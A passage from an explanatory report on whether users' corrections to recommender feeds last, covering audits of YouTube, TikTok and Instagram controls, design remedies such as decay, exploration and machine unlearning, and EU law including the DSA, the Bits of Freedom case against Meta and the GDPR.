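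The measures also differ, because Liu and colleagues counted every video on a topic, while Mozilla counted videos similar to one rejected video. Neither set of figures is very precise. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, each homepage percentage for one strategy and one topic is based on five accounts with ten recommendations each, so a single video changes it by two percentage points. Mozilla's study was much larger, but it pooled all the pairs in a group to calculate its percentages, which gives more weight to volunteers with more pairs. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that averaging by rejected video or by participant made no meaningful difference.

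Mozilla's rate of 39% comes from pairs of videos that were more alike than usual, because an early version of a machine learning model had picked them out for the assistants to check. The finished model estimated that about 2.3% of the control group's recommendations in general were bad. Most of what YouTube recommended after a rejection was therefore unlike the rejected video, even when YouTube had received no signal. That rate may still be far too high for someone who finds war footage distressing.

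In the automated test, leaving a topic alone did not reduce its share of recommendations. The share rose by 32% on average for accounts that only refreshed the homepage, though the rise was not statistically significant. It fell by 38% for accounts that watched politically neutral news instead. None of the strategies had a significant effect on the videos that YouTube recommends beside one that is playing. Mozilla likewise found that its volunteers' feedback was less effective there than on the homepage, and suggests that YouTube relies more on the current video when choosing those recommendations.

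To see how long the effects last, Mozilla compared recommendations within a week of a rejection, within four weeks, and after that. The controls' effect did not change significantly, and bad recommendations became rarer over time in every group, perhaps because YouTube's estimate of an interest fades when nothing renews it. Yet one volunteer told Mozilla, "Eventually it always comes back." This is compatible with a steady effect, because if a control consistently prevents 11% of unwanted videos, the user will still see most of them and will notice each one.

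The "Don't recommend channel" button removes most recommendations from the rejected channel but can leave many from other channels on the same topic. In Mozilla's control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. The button cut this to about 0.1%, a large reduction but not the complete block its name suggests. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, at most 2% of the recommendations left on the homepage came from channels the accounts had rejected, but between 16% and 24% came from other channels on the same topic. That result would fairly well satisfy someone who was tired of one presenter, but not someone who was tired of politics.

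YouTube rejected Mozilla's conclusions, saying that the report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work" (quoted in infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think*, 2022). The objection has some merit, because volunteers pressed a button labelled "Stop Recommending", but YouTube received only a dislike or a deletion from history, neither of which clearly means that the user wants no similar videos. In one of Mozilla's examples, a user removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. YouTube kept recommending similar medical stories for three months, including one about a man who drank glow sticks and another about a boy who ate 150 gummy vitamins. The user wanted no more of these stories, but the deletion could just as well have meant that they had already seen that video.

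That defence is weaker for "Not interested", and it doesn't help the many people who have never found the button. If people who get unwanted recommendations know the controls about as well as everyone else, the survey figures imply that a little under half of them have used "Not interested" against those recommendations, and fewer than a third have used "Don't recommend channel". A more visible button would probably help. Volunteers who could see Mozilla's button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 among those who could not. That difference was not statistically significant, because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback, but it was significant when Mozilla left out the heaviest users (50 against 23).

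### What people try instead

Many users manage their feeds without using the official controls. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users between December 2022 and February 2023. Nine tried to get rid of unwanted videos by scrolling past them quickly, and only two used "Not Interested". In the later audit, skipping usually had a weaker effect than "Not Interested", and its effect was more easily undone.

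Two interviewees had set up keyword filters. One, who kept seeing wedding videos, blocked "marriage", "married", "engaged", "engagement", "wedding", "bride" and "bridesmaids". The filter removed videos with those words, but similar videos with other hashtags still appeared. Blocking accounts had the same weakness, since the next unwanted video came from a different creator. One man also hesitated to block anyone because he shared his account with his wife, who made videos herself and told him it wasn't the creators' fault. Another participant gave up and deleted the app.

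Several people thought they knew how the unwanted recommendations had started. One said he had been shown videos about antibiotics ever since a friend borrowed his phone to search for a health problem. Another described five weeks of videos after a single search. Others blamed videos that had played on a loop while they were looking away. These are plausible examples of misread preferences, but the users could see only their feeds and had to guess at the cause. Vera and Ghosh also chose people who could describe content they were trying to avoid, so the interviews are good evidence of what such people do but can't be used to estimate how many there are.

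Some users act strategically, partly to influence what the system will infer about them. One study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which surveyed 591 people about Netflix and TikTok, distinguishes two forms of this behaviour. Users may give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to change what the platform shows them, or they may change their ordinary behaviour for the same purpose, such as by scrolling past a video faster than usual. The questionnaire in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) adds a third form, interacting with something so that the platform will show it to other people. A woman who likes her friend's song to help it spread may then find similar songs filling her own feed.

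Users can correct a profile by behaving strategically. Four of the people Vera and Ghosh interviewed deliberately tried to get more of the videos they wanted, for instance by watching them several times. But this makes the log harder to interpret, because a third viewing could mean that the user loved the video or only that they wanted to influence later recommendations. Strategic behaviour can also keep users from reading what they want. If the illness reader had expected months of follow-up articles, she might have left the first one unopened, although she badly wanted to read it. The log would then have shown a lack of interest in the subject she cared about most that week.

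### Controls that only their makers have tested

Instagram's editable list of interests has more published evidence than the other new controls, but all of it comes from Meta. Guo and colleagues report that when users added interests, the average user received at least one matching video for 79.6% of them later the same day. This figure covers only people who went on to watch more than ten videos. By a stricter measure, stated interests accounted for at least 5% of recommendations for 82.6% of eligible users who had stated any. A separate AI model rated 87.2% of the sampled matches as on topic.

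A randomised experiment shows that the control itself causes part of this. When a user adds an interest, Instagram fetches extra videos on the subject, reserves some of the top places for them, and raises their ranking scores. Without these steps, the share of new interests that received a matching video on the first day fell by 33.5 percentage points. Storing the interest alone would have achieved much less, presumably because an ordinary ranker has no clicks on which to base a high score. The assistants that read the label "retracted" and used the preference anyway had a similar problem.

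People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched a stated interest, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, but they skipped more of the matching videos within three seconds and spent 10% less time on each. Some of the matches may have been poor. People may also list interests they approve of but find other videos harder to stop watching. If so, a company that judged the feature by watch time would be inclined to weaken it.

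There is less evidence on removing an interest, although removal is what someone with a stale preference usually needs. Guo and colleagues compared the existing filter alone with a stronger version that also ranks videos similar to the removed interest lower. The stronger version reduced how often removed interests reappeared by 11.8% on the same day, 21.8% at one week, 15.3% at two weeks and 24.0% at four weeks. These are relative reductions, and both groups had a filter. For example, if half of removed interests had been reappearing at four weeks with the existing filter, the stronger version would have reduced that to 38%.

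There is even less evidence on the remaining controls. No one appears to have independently tested Facebook's new tools, requests on Threads, or TikTok's topic controls. The only evidence on TikTok's keyword filters comes from the two people in the interviews. TikTok's refresh and Instagram's reset also seem to be untested, although the platforms promise more from them than from any other control. Liu and colleagues did something similar to a reset on YouTube when they cleared each account's entire activity at the end of a run, but they did this to prepare for the next run and did not include it among the strategies they compared.

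The copying method that Kaplan and colleagues developed would be a good way to test TikTok's reset. Researchers could train an account on cooking videos, make two copies, reset one and open a new account for comparison. If the reset works, the reset copy's feed should look like the new account's and not the other copy's. All three accounts could then watch the same few cooking videos. If cooking recommendations increased faster in the reset copy than in the new account, TikTok would have kept some information from before the reset.

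## What could designers change?

A better design might spare people from having to tap "not interested" forty times to correct their recommendations. The right design depends on the problem. More variety may help a jazz listener who is bored with their recommendations, but it won't stop a shopper's deleted purchase from influencing a trained model.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An interest has gone out of date | Faster decay after a change, or an expiry date | Lost evidence of lasting tastes |
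| Behaviour doesn't show whether a wish has changed | Ask the person | More questions |
| The feed produces its own evidence | Exploration, and less weight for behaviour the system prompted | Worse recommendations in some places, noisier estimates |
| An interest grows because the feed keeps serving it | Limit that topic for that person | Possibly less engagement |
| An instruction fades | Store it as a rule | Less engagement, and rules that go out of date |
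| A model keeps what it learned from deleted records | Unlearning | Computing time and some accuracy |

### Faster forgetting after a change

A designer could reduce the weight of old data slowly by default, and speed this up only when someone's recent behaviour departs sharply from their profile. Faster decay for everyone would discard the old ratings that Koren found useful.

If each choice moves a profile 1% of the way towards the chosen topic, someone who switches entirely from topic A to topic B needs 69 choices before B makes up half the profile. A detector that raises the rate to 10% after ten choices in a row on a topic the profile barely contained would cut this to 16.

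The detector can't distinguish a lasting change of taste from a temporary worry. If the woman who read about her friend's illness opened thirty articles about it in a row, the illness would fill 26% of the slow profile but 89% of the profile with the detector. If the update rate then dropped back to 1%, she would have to choose other topics 58 times to bring the illness below half.

The app could ask her, ideally when the detector goes off, because the two explanations require very different feeds and the app can learn from one answer which is correct. But the question interrupts her at a bad moment, and she may not know yet how long she will want the articles.

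### Expiry dates and reconfirmation

Designers could give each inferred interest an expiry date, so that it lapses unless new evidence renews it. The system then doesn't have to detect that the user has lost interest. An interest in wedding venues might last three months, and an interest in jazz two years.

When inferred interests expire unless renewed, the choice of which actions renew them matters more than the length of the expiry period. If any click renews an interest, a listener who plays jazz because his service offers little else will renew it every day. Searches and newly followed accounts are better grounds for renewal because the feed influences them less.

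The system could also ask the person to reconfirm an interest before it lapses. A profile with 40 interests, each set to lapse after six months, would generate 80 questions a year, and most would waste the person's time because most interests last longer than that. A designer could ask only about interests that fill a large part of the feed and that the person has not renewed without being asked.

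Many people will ignore the question. If the system deletes every interest they don't confirm, it will delete lasting ones too, and their recommendations will be worse until it relearns them. If it keeps unconfirmed interests, the expiry date has no effect for these people. One compromise is to halve an interest's weight after each unanswered question, which leaves an eighth of it after three. Some interests should lapse without a question, since asking the woman whether she still wants to read about the illness would remind her of it.

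No one appears to have published a test of reconfirmation in a working recommender, so these periods are guesses.

### Exploration

Neither decay nor expiry helps much when the feed offers only one topic. A service must sometimes offer the jazz listener folk to learn that he wants it. Exploration reserves some places in the feed for items that the profile does not favour. At the extreme, the whole feed is random. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, point out that a random recommender has no feedback loop, but that its recommendations would be unacceptably poor.

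A little exploration may correct a profile only slightly. In the earlier example, a feed shows only the leading topic to someone who wants B but follows their own taste only one time in five, and the profile stays at about 80% A. If the feed fills one place in ten at random and the system treats the resulting choices like any others, the profile falls only to about 76% A.

The random places are much more useful if the system analyses them separately. In those places the feed offers A and B equally often, so this person chooses A 40% of the time and B 60%, which reveals the preference for B. But the system needs about 100 of these choices to distinguish 40% from an even split with reasonable confidence. That takes fifty days if the person makes twenty choices a day, two of them from random places. More exploration would give an answer sooner, but the person would see more items chosen by chance.

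### Discounting what the system prompted

Krauth and colleagues propose a way to learn from people's responses to ordinary recommendations without treating those responses as free choices. They illustrate the problem with two film viewers, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the service first recommends a drama to both. Both rate it highly, so the service recommends more dramas, gets more high ratings, and wrongly infers that the two have the same taste.

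Ordinary retraining ignores this loop and pools all the ratings as if they were independent. Krauth and colleagues want to estimate how a person would rate an item if something unrelated to those inferences had determined the recommendation. In their model, the loop passes only through the system's own estimates of people's preferences, and the company has those on file. The correction therefore works as follows:

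1. When the system recommends an item, it records the probability *p* with which it chose that item for that person.
2. It collects the person's rating.
3. At the next retraining, it multiplies the influence of that rating by a weight based on 1/*p*.
4. It makes new recommendations from the retrained model, records their probabilities, and repeats the process.

This is a form of inverse propensity scoring, except that the company has recorded the chance of each recommendation and doesn't have to estimate it. If a service had a 40% chance of recommending each of ten dramas and a 4% chance of recommending one science fiction film, weights of 1/*p* would make the ten dramas together count as much as the one film.

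Services often refuse to recommend the same item to the same person twice, which requires a more complicated weight. If the system makes one recommendation at a time and there are *N* possible pairs of a user and an item, a rating from step *s* has this weight at the current step *t*:

weight = *N*/(*N* − *s*) × [(*t* − *s*) + (*N* − *t*)/(*N* − *s* + 1) × 1/*p*]

The term *t* − *s* makes up for the steps since the rating, during which the pair could not come up again. The fraction before 1/*p* corrects for the larger number of pairs available at earlier steps. If the system had always chosen at random from the remaining pairs, *p* would be 1/(*N* − *s* + 1) and every weight would equal *N*, so the formula corrects only the distortion caused by the system's own inferences.

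The simple weight of 1/*p* assumes *positivity*, meaning that the system could have recommended any set of items to any set of users at any step. The version for services that avoid repeats requires only that the system had some chance of recommending each item to each person at some step. This version also assumes that recommending an item doesn't affect ratings of other items, or ratings by other users, at the same step, and that people's responses to a recommendation stay the same over time.

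That last assumption excludes people whose tastes have changed, whom this method would ideally help. Krauth and colleagues say that designers could add a model of changing preferences, but none of their experiments uses one. The correction also can't remove a preference that the recommendations created. If chess clips have made someone love chess, their high ratings for chess are accurate. The method also depends on some exploration, because a service that always shows the top-scoring item gives every other item zero probability of being shown, and no weight can make up for the missing ratings.

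All the results come from simulations. In a test with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the average squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier correction reduced it to 1.90. The correction also improved accuracy in two other simulated services, although a model trained on randomly chosen items was usually more accurate. The correction made users' recommendations less alike in one of these services and more alike in the other. Training on random data also made them more alike in that second service, so feedback probably didn't cause the similarity there.

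### Facebook's study of preference amplification

Correcting the training data does not account for the person's experience, even though repeated exposure may strengthen an interest. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) studied this possibility in theory and then ran an experiment on Facebook.

Like the equations of Curmei and colleagues, their model represents a person's estimated preferences and an item as lists of numbers, *u* and *x*. The item's score is *u* · *x*, and a positive score predicts that the person will like it. A setting called β controls how much more often high-scoring items appear, with a lower β meaning more exploration. Each item's chance of appearing is proportional to *e* raised to the power β × score. With two items scoring 1 and 0, the first appears 62% of the time if β is 0.5 and 88% if β is 2.

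The crucial assumption is that people's tastes drift beyond the system's estimate. For an item with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that the person will like it. For someone moderately open to influence, the model sets the true chance at 79%. The system detects that its estimate was too low and raises it, but the true chance then exceeds the new prediction too. For items with negative scores, the true chance is always lower than the prediction.

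On average, each update therefore has the form

new *u* = *u* + Σ *c*(*u* · *x*)*x*

where the sum runs over all items and every *c* is positive. An item the system expects the person to like pulls *u* towards it, and an item it expects them to dislike pushes *u* away. Either way, *u* gets longer. The only exception would be a *u* that gave every item a score of zero. Kalimeris and colleagues rule this out by requiring that *u* doesn't start at zero and that the matrix of item features has full rank, which means that the items between them vary in every direction the profile can point. Most large catalogues probably meet this condition.

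Under these conditions, the estimated preferences grow at every step. This doesn't prove that they grow without limit, because a quantity can keep rising by ever smaller amounts and level off. The evidence for unlimited growth is that *u* kept growing in simulations of 200 to 750 steps, on invented items and on data from MovieLens and Yahoo. A higher β concentrated recommendations faster on the items the person seemed to like at the start.

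The result depends heavily on the assumption about drift. If a person's taste levelled off, the system's estimate could catch up and the growth would stop.

One study simulated people with an initial attraction to a rare kind of problematic video. Reducing such videos from 1% of the catalogue to 0.1% did not stop their share of these people's recommendations from rising, because ordinary but similar items still led the recommender to them. This supports limiting a topic for the people who see too much of it, rather than only removing some of it for everyone.

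One personalised limit is to update *u* more slowly as time passes. In one version, each update has an eleventh of its original strength after 200 steps. This reduced amplification in the simulations, but it would also make a stale profile last longer. To address both problems, a designer could slow the growth of strong interests while letting them decline at the usual rate.

Kalimeris and colleagues considered it infeasible to change how the production system learned, so for the live experiment they changed its scores. They looked for users for whom, on average over a week, more than 25% of videos contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. In the treatment group, they multiplied those videos' scores by 0.1. The treatment and control groups each had about 37,000 users.

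Over three weeks, the treatment group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and its overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. This is good evidence that a platform can cut back a heavily served topic for three weeks without losing engagement, for this kind of video. It is weaker evidence for the theory of amplification, because the lower scores would have reduced exposure even if nobody's taste had drifted. Nobody asked the users what they wanted, so the experiment corrected what the company considered excessive, which may not have matched what the users considered excessive.

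### A signal or a rule

The system can store a user's explicit instruction as a *signal*, which is weighed against everything the user does next, or as a *rule*, which is kept separate from the profile. Instagram stores the interests that people remove as rules.

Castells and Jannach note that production recommenders typically apply business rules, such as marketing constraints, after the main algorithm has ranked the items. Platforms could enforce a reader's instructions at the same stage.

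Trattner argues that an instruction to limit a topic needs a clear scope and duration, because seeing less of it, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests. A pause should not end early because someone reads one related article, but he would let a softer "show less" request keep adapting to behaviour, provided that people know it will. He also wants people to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing useful ones or the accounts they deliberately follow. The platform should explain what will fill the space, which could be followed sources, chosen topics, popular items or a mixture.

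Suppose a reader whose town has flooded writes, "No disaster videos for a month, keep my local newspaper." Disasters make up 40% of her profile, which has 5% decay. In the signal version below, the system counts her instruction as twenty choices of other topics. For simplicity, the percentages ignore her other choices that month.

| Day | What happens | Stored as a signal | Stored as a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
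| 1 | She gives the instruction | Disasters fall to 14% of her profile | The system stops recommending disaster videos |
| 4 | She opens three flood reports in her newspaper | Disasters rise to 27% | The rule still applies |
| 12 | An earthquake makes disaster videos popular everywhere | The videos score well and return to her feed | Only videos that the filter fails to recognise get through |
| 31 | The month ends | Nothing in the profile marks the date | The app asks whether to extend the pause |

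If most of the newspaper's articles that week are about the flood, they resemble what she rejected, so the signal could lower their scores too. A rule can exempt the newspaper.

But the app still has to interpret the rule. If the newspaper posts a video of the flood, her sentence could be read as a request to hide it or to keep it. Trattner suggests that the app should show how it has understood a request and let the person correct it. It could reply, "I'll hide disaster videos except those from your newspaper. You can still find others by searching." She could then extend the ban to the newspaper's videos while keeping its articles.

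The designer also has to decide what happens on day 32. If the system froze its estimate of her interest in disasters during the pause, the videos would come back as often as before. The system could instead let the estimate decay as usual and ask her before restoring it.

Filtering rules also have drawbacks. A filter for disaster videos will miss some and may hide a documentary about volcanoes. The platform should exempt official emergency warnings, since people who don't want to see videos of floods still need flood warnings. Rules without an end date will pile up, and after a few years a person may forget why a subject never appears.

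### Why deleting a record may not be enough

A rule only hides a topic, but someone who deletes part of their history may expect the system to forget it. If a model has already trained on the deleted history, its parameters (the numbers it uses to make predictions) still reflect it.

Suppose a man buys a fishing rod as a present and later deletes it from his purchase history. When the shop trained its recommendation model, that purchase slightly changed the numbers representing him, fishing rods and everything else that rod buyers tend to buy. No single number stores the purchase, so the shop can't simply find it and remove it.

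*Recommendation unlearning* aims to make the model behave as if it had never trained on the deleted records. The obvious way is to retrain from scratch without them, but this is expensive. For *ERASE*, a set of tests for unlearning methods, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders have millions of users. Deletions at these companies took effect only at the next retraining, which happened weekly or monthly.

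Exact unlearning reduces the computation needed for retraining by splitting the training data into parts and training a separate sub-model on each. When someone deletes a record, the company retrains only the sub-model that used it, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) explains. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2025) notes that this saves less computation when deletion requests affect many parts at once.

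*Approximate* unlearning adjusts the existing model and may leave some of a deleted record's influence in place. One approach estimates how the record shifted the model's parameters and moves them back. Another damages what the model learned from the record, then repairs the model with a little training on the remaining data.

*Explain, Then Forget* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes only a model's output. It is for small shops that rent a recommender from another company and can't alter it. For each recommended item, the provider calculates which past actions the recommendation depends on. If the man's rod purchase is the main reason for recommending tackle, deleting the purchase lowers the score for tackle but not for the novels he likes. Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to full retraining on three public datasets. However, the model still contains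 what it learned from the purchase, so the method suits someone who wants better recommendations more than someone who wants the information gone.

### What the unlearning tests found

*Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (Lubitzsch, Ovcharenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary experiment that simulated people asking a grocery service to forget their purchases of alcohol or meat, as a recovering alcoholic or a new vegetarian might. The service handled the requests one at a time, from about 1,000 people for alcohol and 650 for meat. The last two columns show how many of them still had such a product among their top 20 recommendations after all the requests had been handled.

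| Method | Seconds per request | Alcohol | Meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | about 3,000 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Fanchuan (scrambles predictions for the deleted records, then repairs) | 6 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Kookmin (resets 1% of parameters, then repairs) | 46 | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| SCIF (estimates and reverses the record's effect), with a limit on each correction | 96 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| SCIF without the limit | 39 to 55 | 28% | 72% |

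Unlearning can be fast and effective, but a small technical choice, such as whether to limit the size of corrections, can ruin it. Without the limit, a few huge corrections damaged the model, and every later request started from the damaged version.

The larger ERASE tests, with nine datasets and nine recommenders, were less encouraging. At least one approximate method matched retraining in most settings, but no method was reliable in all of them, and several got worse as requests accumulated. Few methods met the team's standard for practical use, which was to run about a thousand times faster than retraining and come within roughly 1% of its results.

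Even perfect deletion, where models were retrained without the deleted records, often failed to remove the topic from recommendations. On a set of Amazon book reviews, the retrained models still recommended something from the sensitive category to 77% or 78% of the people who had asked for it to be forgotten. On MovieLens, the figure was below 0.1%. On the grocery data used in the 2025 experiment, it was 37% for one recommender and 63% for another, so the earlier near-zero results do not carry over even to similar conditions.

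One unlearning method severely reduced the recommender's accuracy, yet its suggestions still included the category for about 80% of these people, probably because the category was common among the books. A recommender can also infer an interest from a person's other purchases or from similar people. Someone who wants no more alcohol in their recommendations therefore needs a rule that blocks it, even if the shop also unlearns their purchases.

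*Pre-training for Recommendation Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar result for single items. Unlearning one interaction sharply lowered that item's score, but the scores of similar items fell only slightly, and those items could still appear. They might become noticeably less likely to appear once someone had removed many of them. Such a small effect on similar items is reasonable if the man only wants to correct one purchase, but not if he is tired of fishing altogether.

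Tests of unlearning may also provide little evidence about stale preferences. *Obliviate* (2026) notes that deleting a person's real favourites changes what the model should predict, which makes a fall in accuracy hard to interpret. Its tests therefore add fake interactions with items that people seem unlikely to enjoy, then delete them. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it resembles removing a misread click. An old favourite fits the rest of a person's history much better, so the model is more likely to infer it again from the remaining records.

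### Testing whether a correction lasts

Trattner proposes testing corrections over time, by checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces a topic against a suitable baseline. The copying method that Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok would make such a test possible. For the instruction about disaster videos, it could run as follows:

1. Train an account on disaster videos and a local newspaper. Using two interests allows the test to detect damage to the one that the person wants to keep.
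2. Copy the account. Give the instruction to half of the copies, leave the others uncorrected, and open new accounts with no history.
3. Have every account skip disaster videos. Then repeat the test with accounts that open one flood report a week, because a pause should survive that.
4. On days 1, 7, 14 and 28, record the topic's share of the feed and the percentage of accounts with at least one disaster video in their first 20 recommendations. Record the newspaper's share too, and what has filled the space.
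5. After the pause ends, play the same few disaster videos on every account and compare how quickly the topic grows.

The share of the old interest that still affects the feed is

(corrected account − new account) / (uncorrected account − new account)

Suppose that on day 7 disaster videos make up 30% of the uncorrected feeds, 8% of the corrected ones and 5% of the new ones. The corrected feeds are 3 points above the new ones, compared with 25 points for the uncorrected feeds, so 12% of the old effect remains after the correction. If the figures on day 28 are 25%, 15% and 5%, that share has risen to half.

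The test needs more accounts than most audits have used. If half of the uncorrected accounts and a fifth of the corrected ones would get a disaster video in their first 20 recommendations, testers need about 40 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Automated accounts have no wishes, so a platform should also run the test with volunteers. It could randomly store some volunteers' instructions as rules and others' as signals, then ask them all each week whether the feed matches what they want now. It should report the answers separately for people whose wishes have recently changed, and check whether they can work out how to change their instructions again.

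## What does the law require?

As of December 2026, whether the law requires a user's correction to last depends on the user's country and age, and on how much they want to change. Several laws help people who want to turn personalisation off altogether, but the law gives much less help to someone who wants to keep a personalised feed and remove one interest from it.

### Two articles of the Digital Services Act

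The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, and two of its articles deal with control over recommenders. Article 27 applies to platforms in general, not only the largest (Verfassungsblog, 2023), though the Act exempts small companies. A platform's terms and conditions must set out, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender, meaning the criteria that matter most in deciding what to suggest, and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also list any options people have for changing those parameters.

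Article 27(3) also requires a platform that offers several ways of ordering its content to let people choose one, and change their choice at any time, through a control that is directly and easily accessible from the part of the service where the ordering happens. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* ties the duty of easy access to options that the platform's own terms mention. The company decides which options exist, and if it offers none, this article doesn't require it to provide a control.

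Article 38 also requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on *profiling*. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like a person's interests or behaviour. A feed of followed accounts in date order would normally qualify as such an option.

As Trattner notes, neither article imposes a general requirement for a full reset. The woman who read about her friend's illness can use Article 38 to get a feed that isn't based on her profile. But the article doesn't require the platform to delete the profile, so content about the illness may return when she switches back.

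### Must a choice of feed last?

A Dutch court has ruled on how long a choice under these articles must last. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta in Amsterdam shortly before the Dutch parliamentary elections of October 2025. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but the group complained that the option was hard to find and that the apps went back to the profiled feed at the start of every session and when users moved between sections. *Ineffective by design* (Matteo Fabbri, 2026) describes the complaint in detail.

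On 2 October 2025 the district court ruled for Bits of Freedom in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases that leads to a provisional order. It reasoned that users who deliberately choose a feed without profiling are not deciding to undo that choice when they move to another part of the app. The court held that making people choose again each time they open the app did not fit the wording of Article 27(3), caused "choice fatigue" and conflicted with the DSA's ban on manipulative design in Article 25.

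The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice when they change sections or close and reopen the app, and to make the option easy to find in several places where it was not. It set a penalty of €100,000 for each day Meta failed to comply, up to €5 million.

Meta appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the order until the end of 2025. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users were not due to see them until mid-March. On 10 March, the court upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, rather than the €100 million Bits of Freedom had asked for.

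The appeal judgment gives only limited support to the reading of Article 27(3). Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, so the appeal judges ruled mainly on urgency and penalties. The withdrawal came one working day before the hearing, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*, an account from the claimant's side. Meta still disputes the finding and plans to contest it in full proceedings. Bits of Freedom announced in May 2026 that Meta had also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check how the lower courts applied the law but will not reconsider the facts. The Supreme Court had not ruled when Fabbri wrote in July.

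The appeal judges also rejected some of what Bits of Freedom wanted. They found that a small downward arrow beside "For You" showed clearly enough that there was a menu. They did not consider the group's complaint that the feed without profiling lacked useful functions, because the group had not based a claim on it. A platform might therefore preserve a person's choice of feed and still make that feed unpleasant to use.

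The order covers only the choice between feeds, and only in the Netherlands. Its reasoning could extend to requests to stop recommending a topic. If changing sections does not undo a choice of feed, opening one article about an illness arguably does not undo a request to stop recommending content about it. But a court would first have to accept that Article 27(3) covers topic controls. Meta argues that such questions are for the European Commission and other regulators to decide, and the Commission had issued no official interpretation of Article 27(3) by the time of Fabbri's article.

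### Guidelines for minors and the Commission's cases

The Commission has come closer to addressing the problem of returning topics in its guidance on children. Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms accessible to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission recommends that minors be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. It also recommends that platforms rely more on what minors deliberately tell them than on signals such as viewing time.

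These guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether a platform has met its duty under Article 28. A platform can choose other measures if they protect minors well enough. A platform that ignores the recommendation on resets is therefore not automatically in breach, though it has more to justify. Adults can't rely on the guidelines.

The Commission's case against TikTok concerns compulsive use. The Commission opened formal proceedings in February 2024 and preliminarily found in February 2026 that TikTok's design breached the DSA. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and suggested that TikTok might have to introduce effective breaks and change how it recommends videos. TikTok has a chance to reply, and only a later decision can establish a breach and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

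In July 2026 the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta. In both cases it objects to features that keep people scrolling. A platform could fix those features and still show people topics they had rejected, although a less aggressive recommender might do so less often.

The Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that would cover unfair personalisation, could directly address topics that users have rejected. According to Trattner, the Act was still in preparation in November 2026, so it does not yet give anyone any rights.

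### What the GDPR offers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since 2018. Five of its provisions are relevant to inferred interests, though it has no rule specifically about recommendations.

| Provision | What the company must do | Difficulty with an inferred interest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d) | Keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date | The inference may correctly predict clicks |
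| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | Keep identifiable data no longer than its purpose requires | The law sets no fixed period |
| Rectification, Article 16 | Correct inaccurate data at the person's request | A vector contains no plain statement to correct |
| Erasure, Article 17 | Delete data on certain grounds, for example when it no longer needs them | Later behaviour can lead to the same inference |
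| Objection, Article 21 | Stop processing based on its "legitimate interests", unless it has compelling grounds to continue | Outside direct marketing, the right doesn't apply if the company relies on consent or a contract |

The right to object is absolute for direct marketing, including the profiling behind it. A person who objects to personalised advertising of this kind doesn't have to give a reason, and the company can't argue that its own interests matter more.

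Lawyers disagree about how far these rights extend to data that a company has inferred. A record that a woman opened thirty articles about an illness is plainly her personal data, but it is less clear how to treat the company's inference that she is interested in the illness.

In *YS and Others*, a 2014 case on residence permits, the EU Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not itself personal data, although it contained some. In *Nowak* (2017), about an accountancy exam, the Court took a broader view and held that personal data can include opinions and assessments that relate to a person, such as an examiner's comments. It also said that whether data is accurate depends on why it was collected. An exam script exists to show what the candidate knew, so a candidate can't use rectification to replace wrong answers with right ones.

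The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines on profiling that the rights to rectification and erasure cover both the data that goes into a profile and the profile itself. They also acknowledge a difficulty with correcting predictions. If a medical system places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease and the patient never becomes ill, the entry may still be correct as a statement about probability.

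The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the Court's decisions leave people with too little control over what companies infer about them. They proposed a new right for high-risk inferences that would require companies to justify in advance why the data is relevant and the method reliable.

For a recommender, much of this dispute depends on what an entry such as "interested in illness" means. If it means that the woman read many articles about the illness, it is true and will stay true. If it is a forecast that she will click on the next one, it may also be true. If it is meant to describe what she wants now, it is false, and she is best placed to know that. Under the reasoning in *Nowak*, a company that says it stores interests to show people what they want should find it harder to defend an entry that the person rejects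 than a company that says it is only predicting engagement.

Storage limitation is similarly hard to apply. A company can argue that old behaviour still improves its predictions, and the tests of very long histories at Douyin and Kuaishou support that argument. The woman would have to reply that predicting clicks better is not a sufficient purpose for keeping the records.

### Data without a time limit

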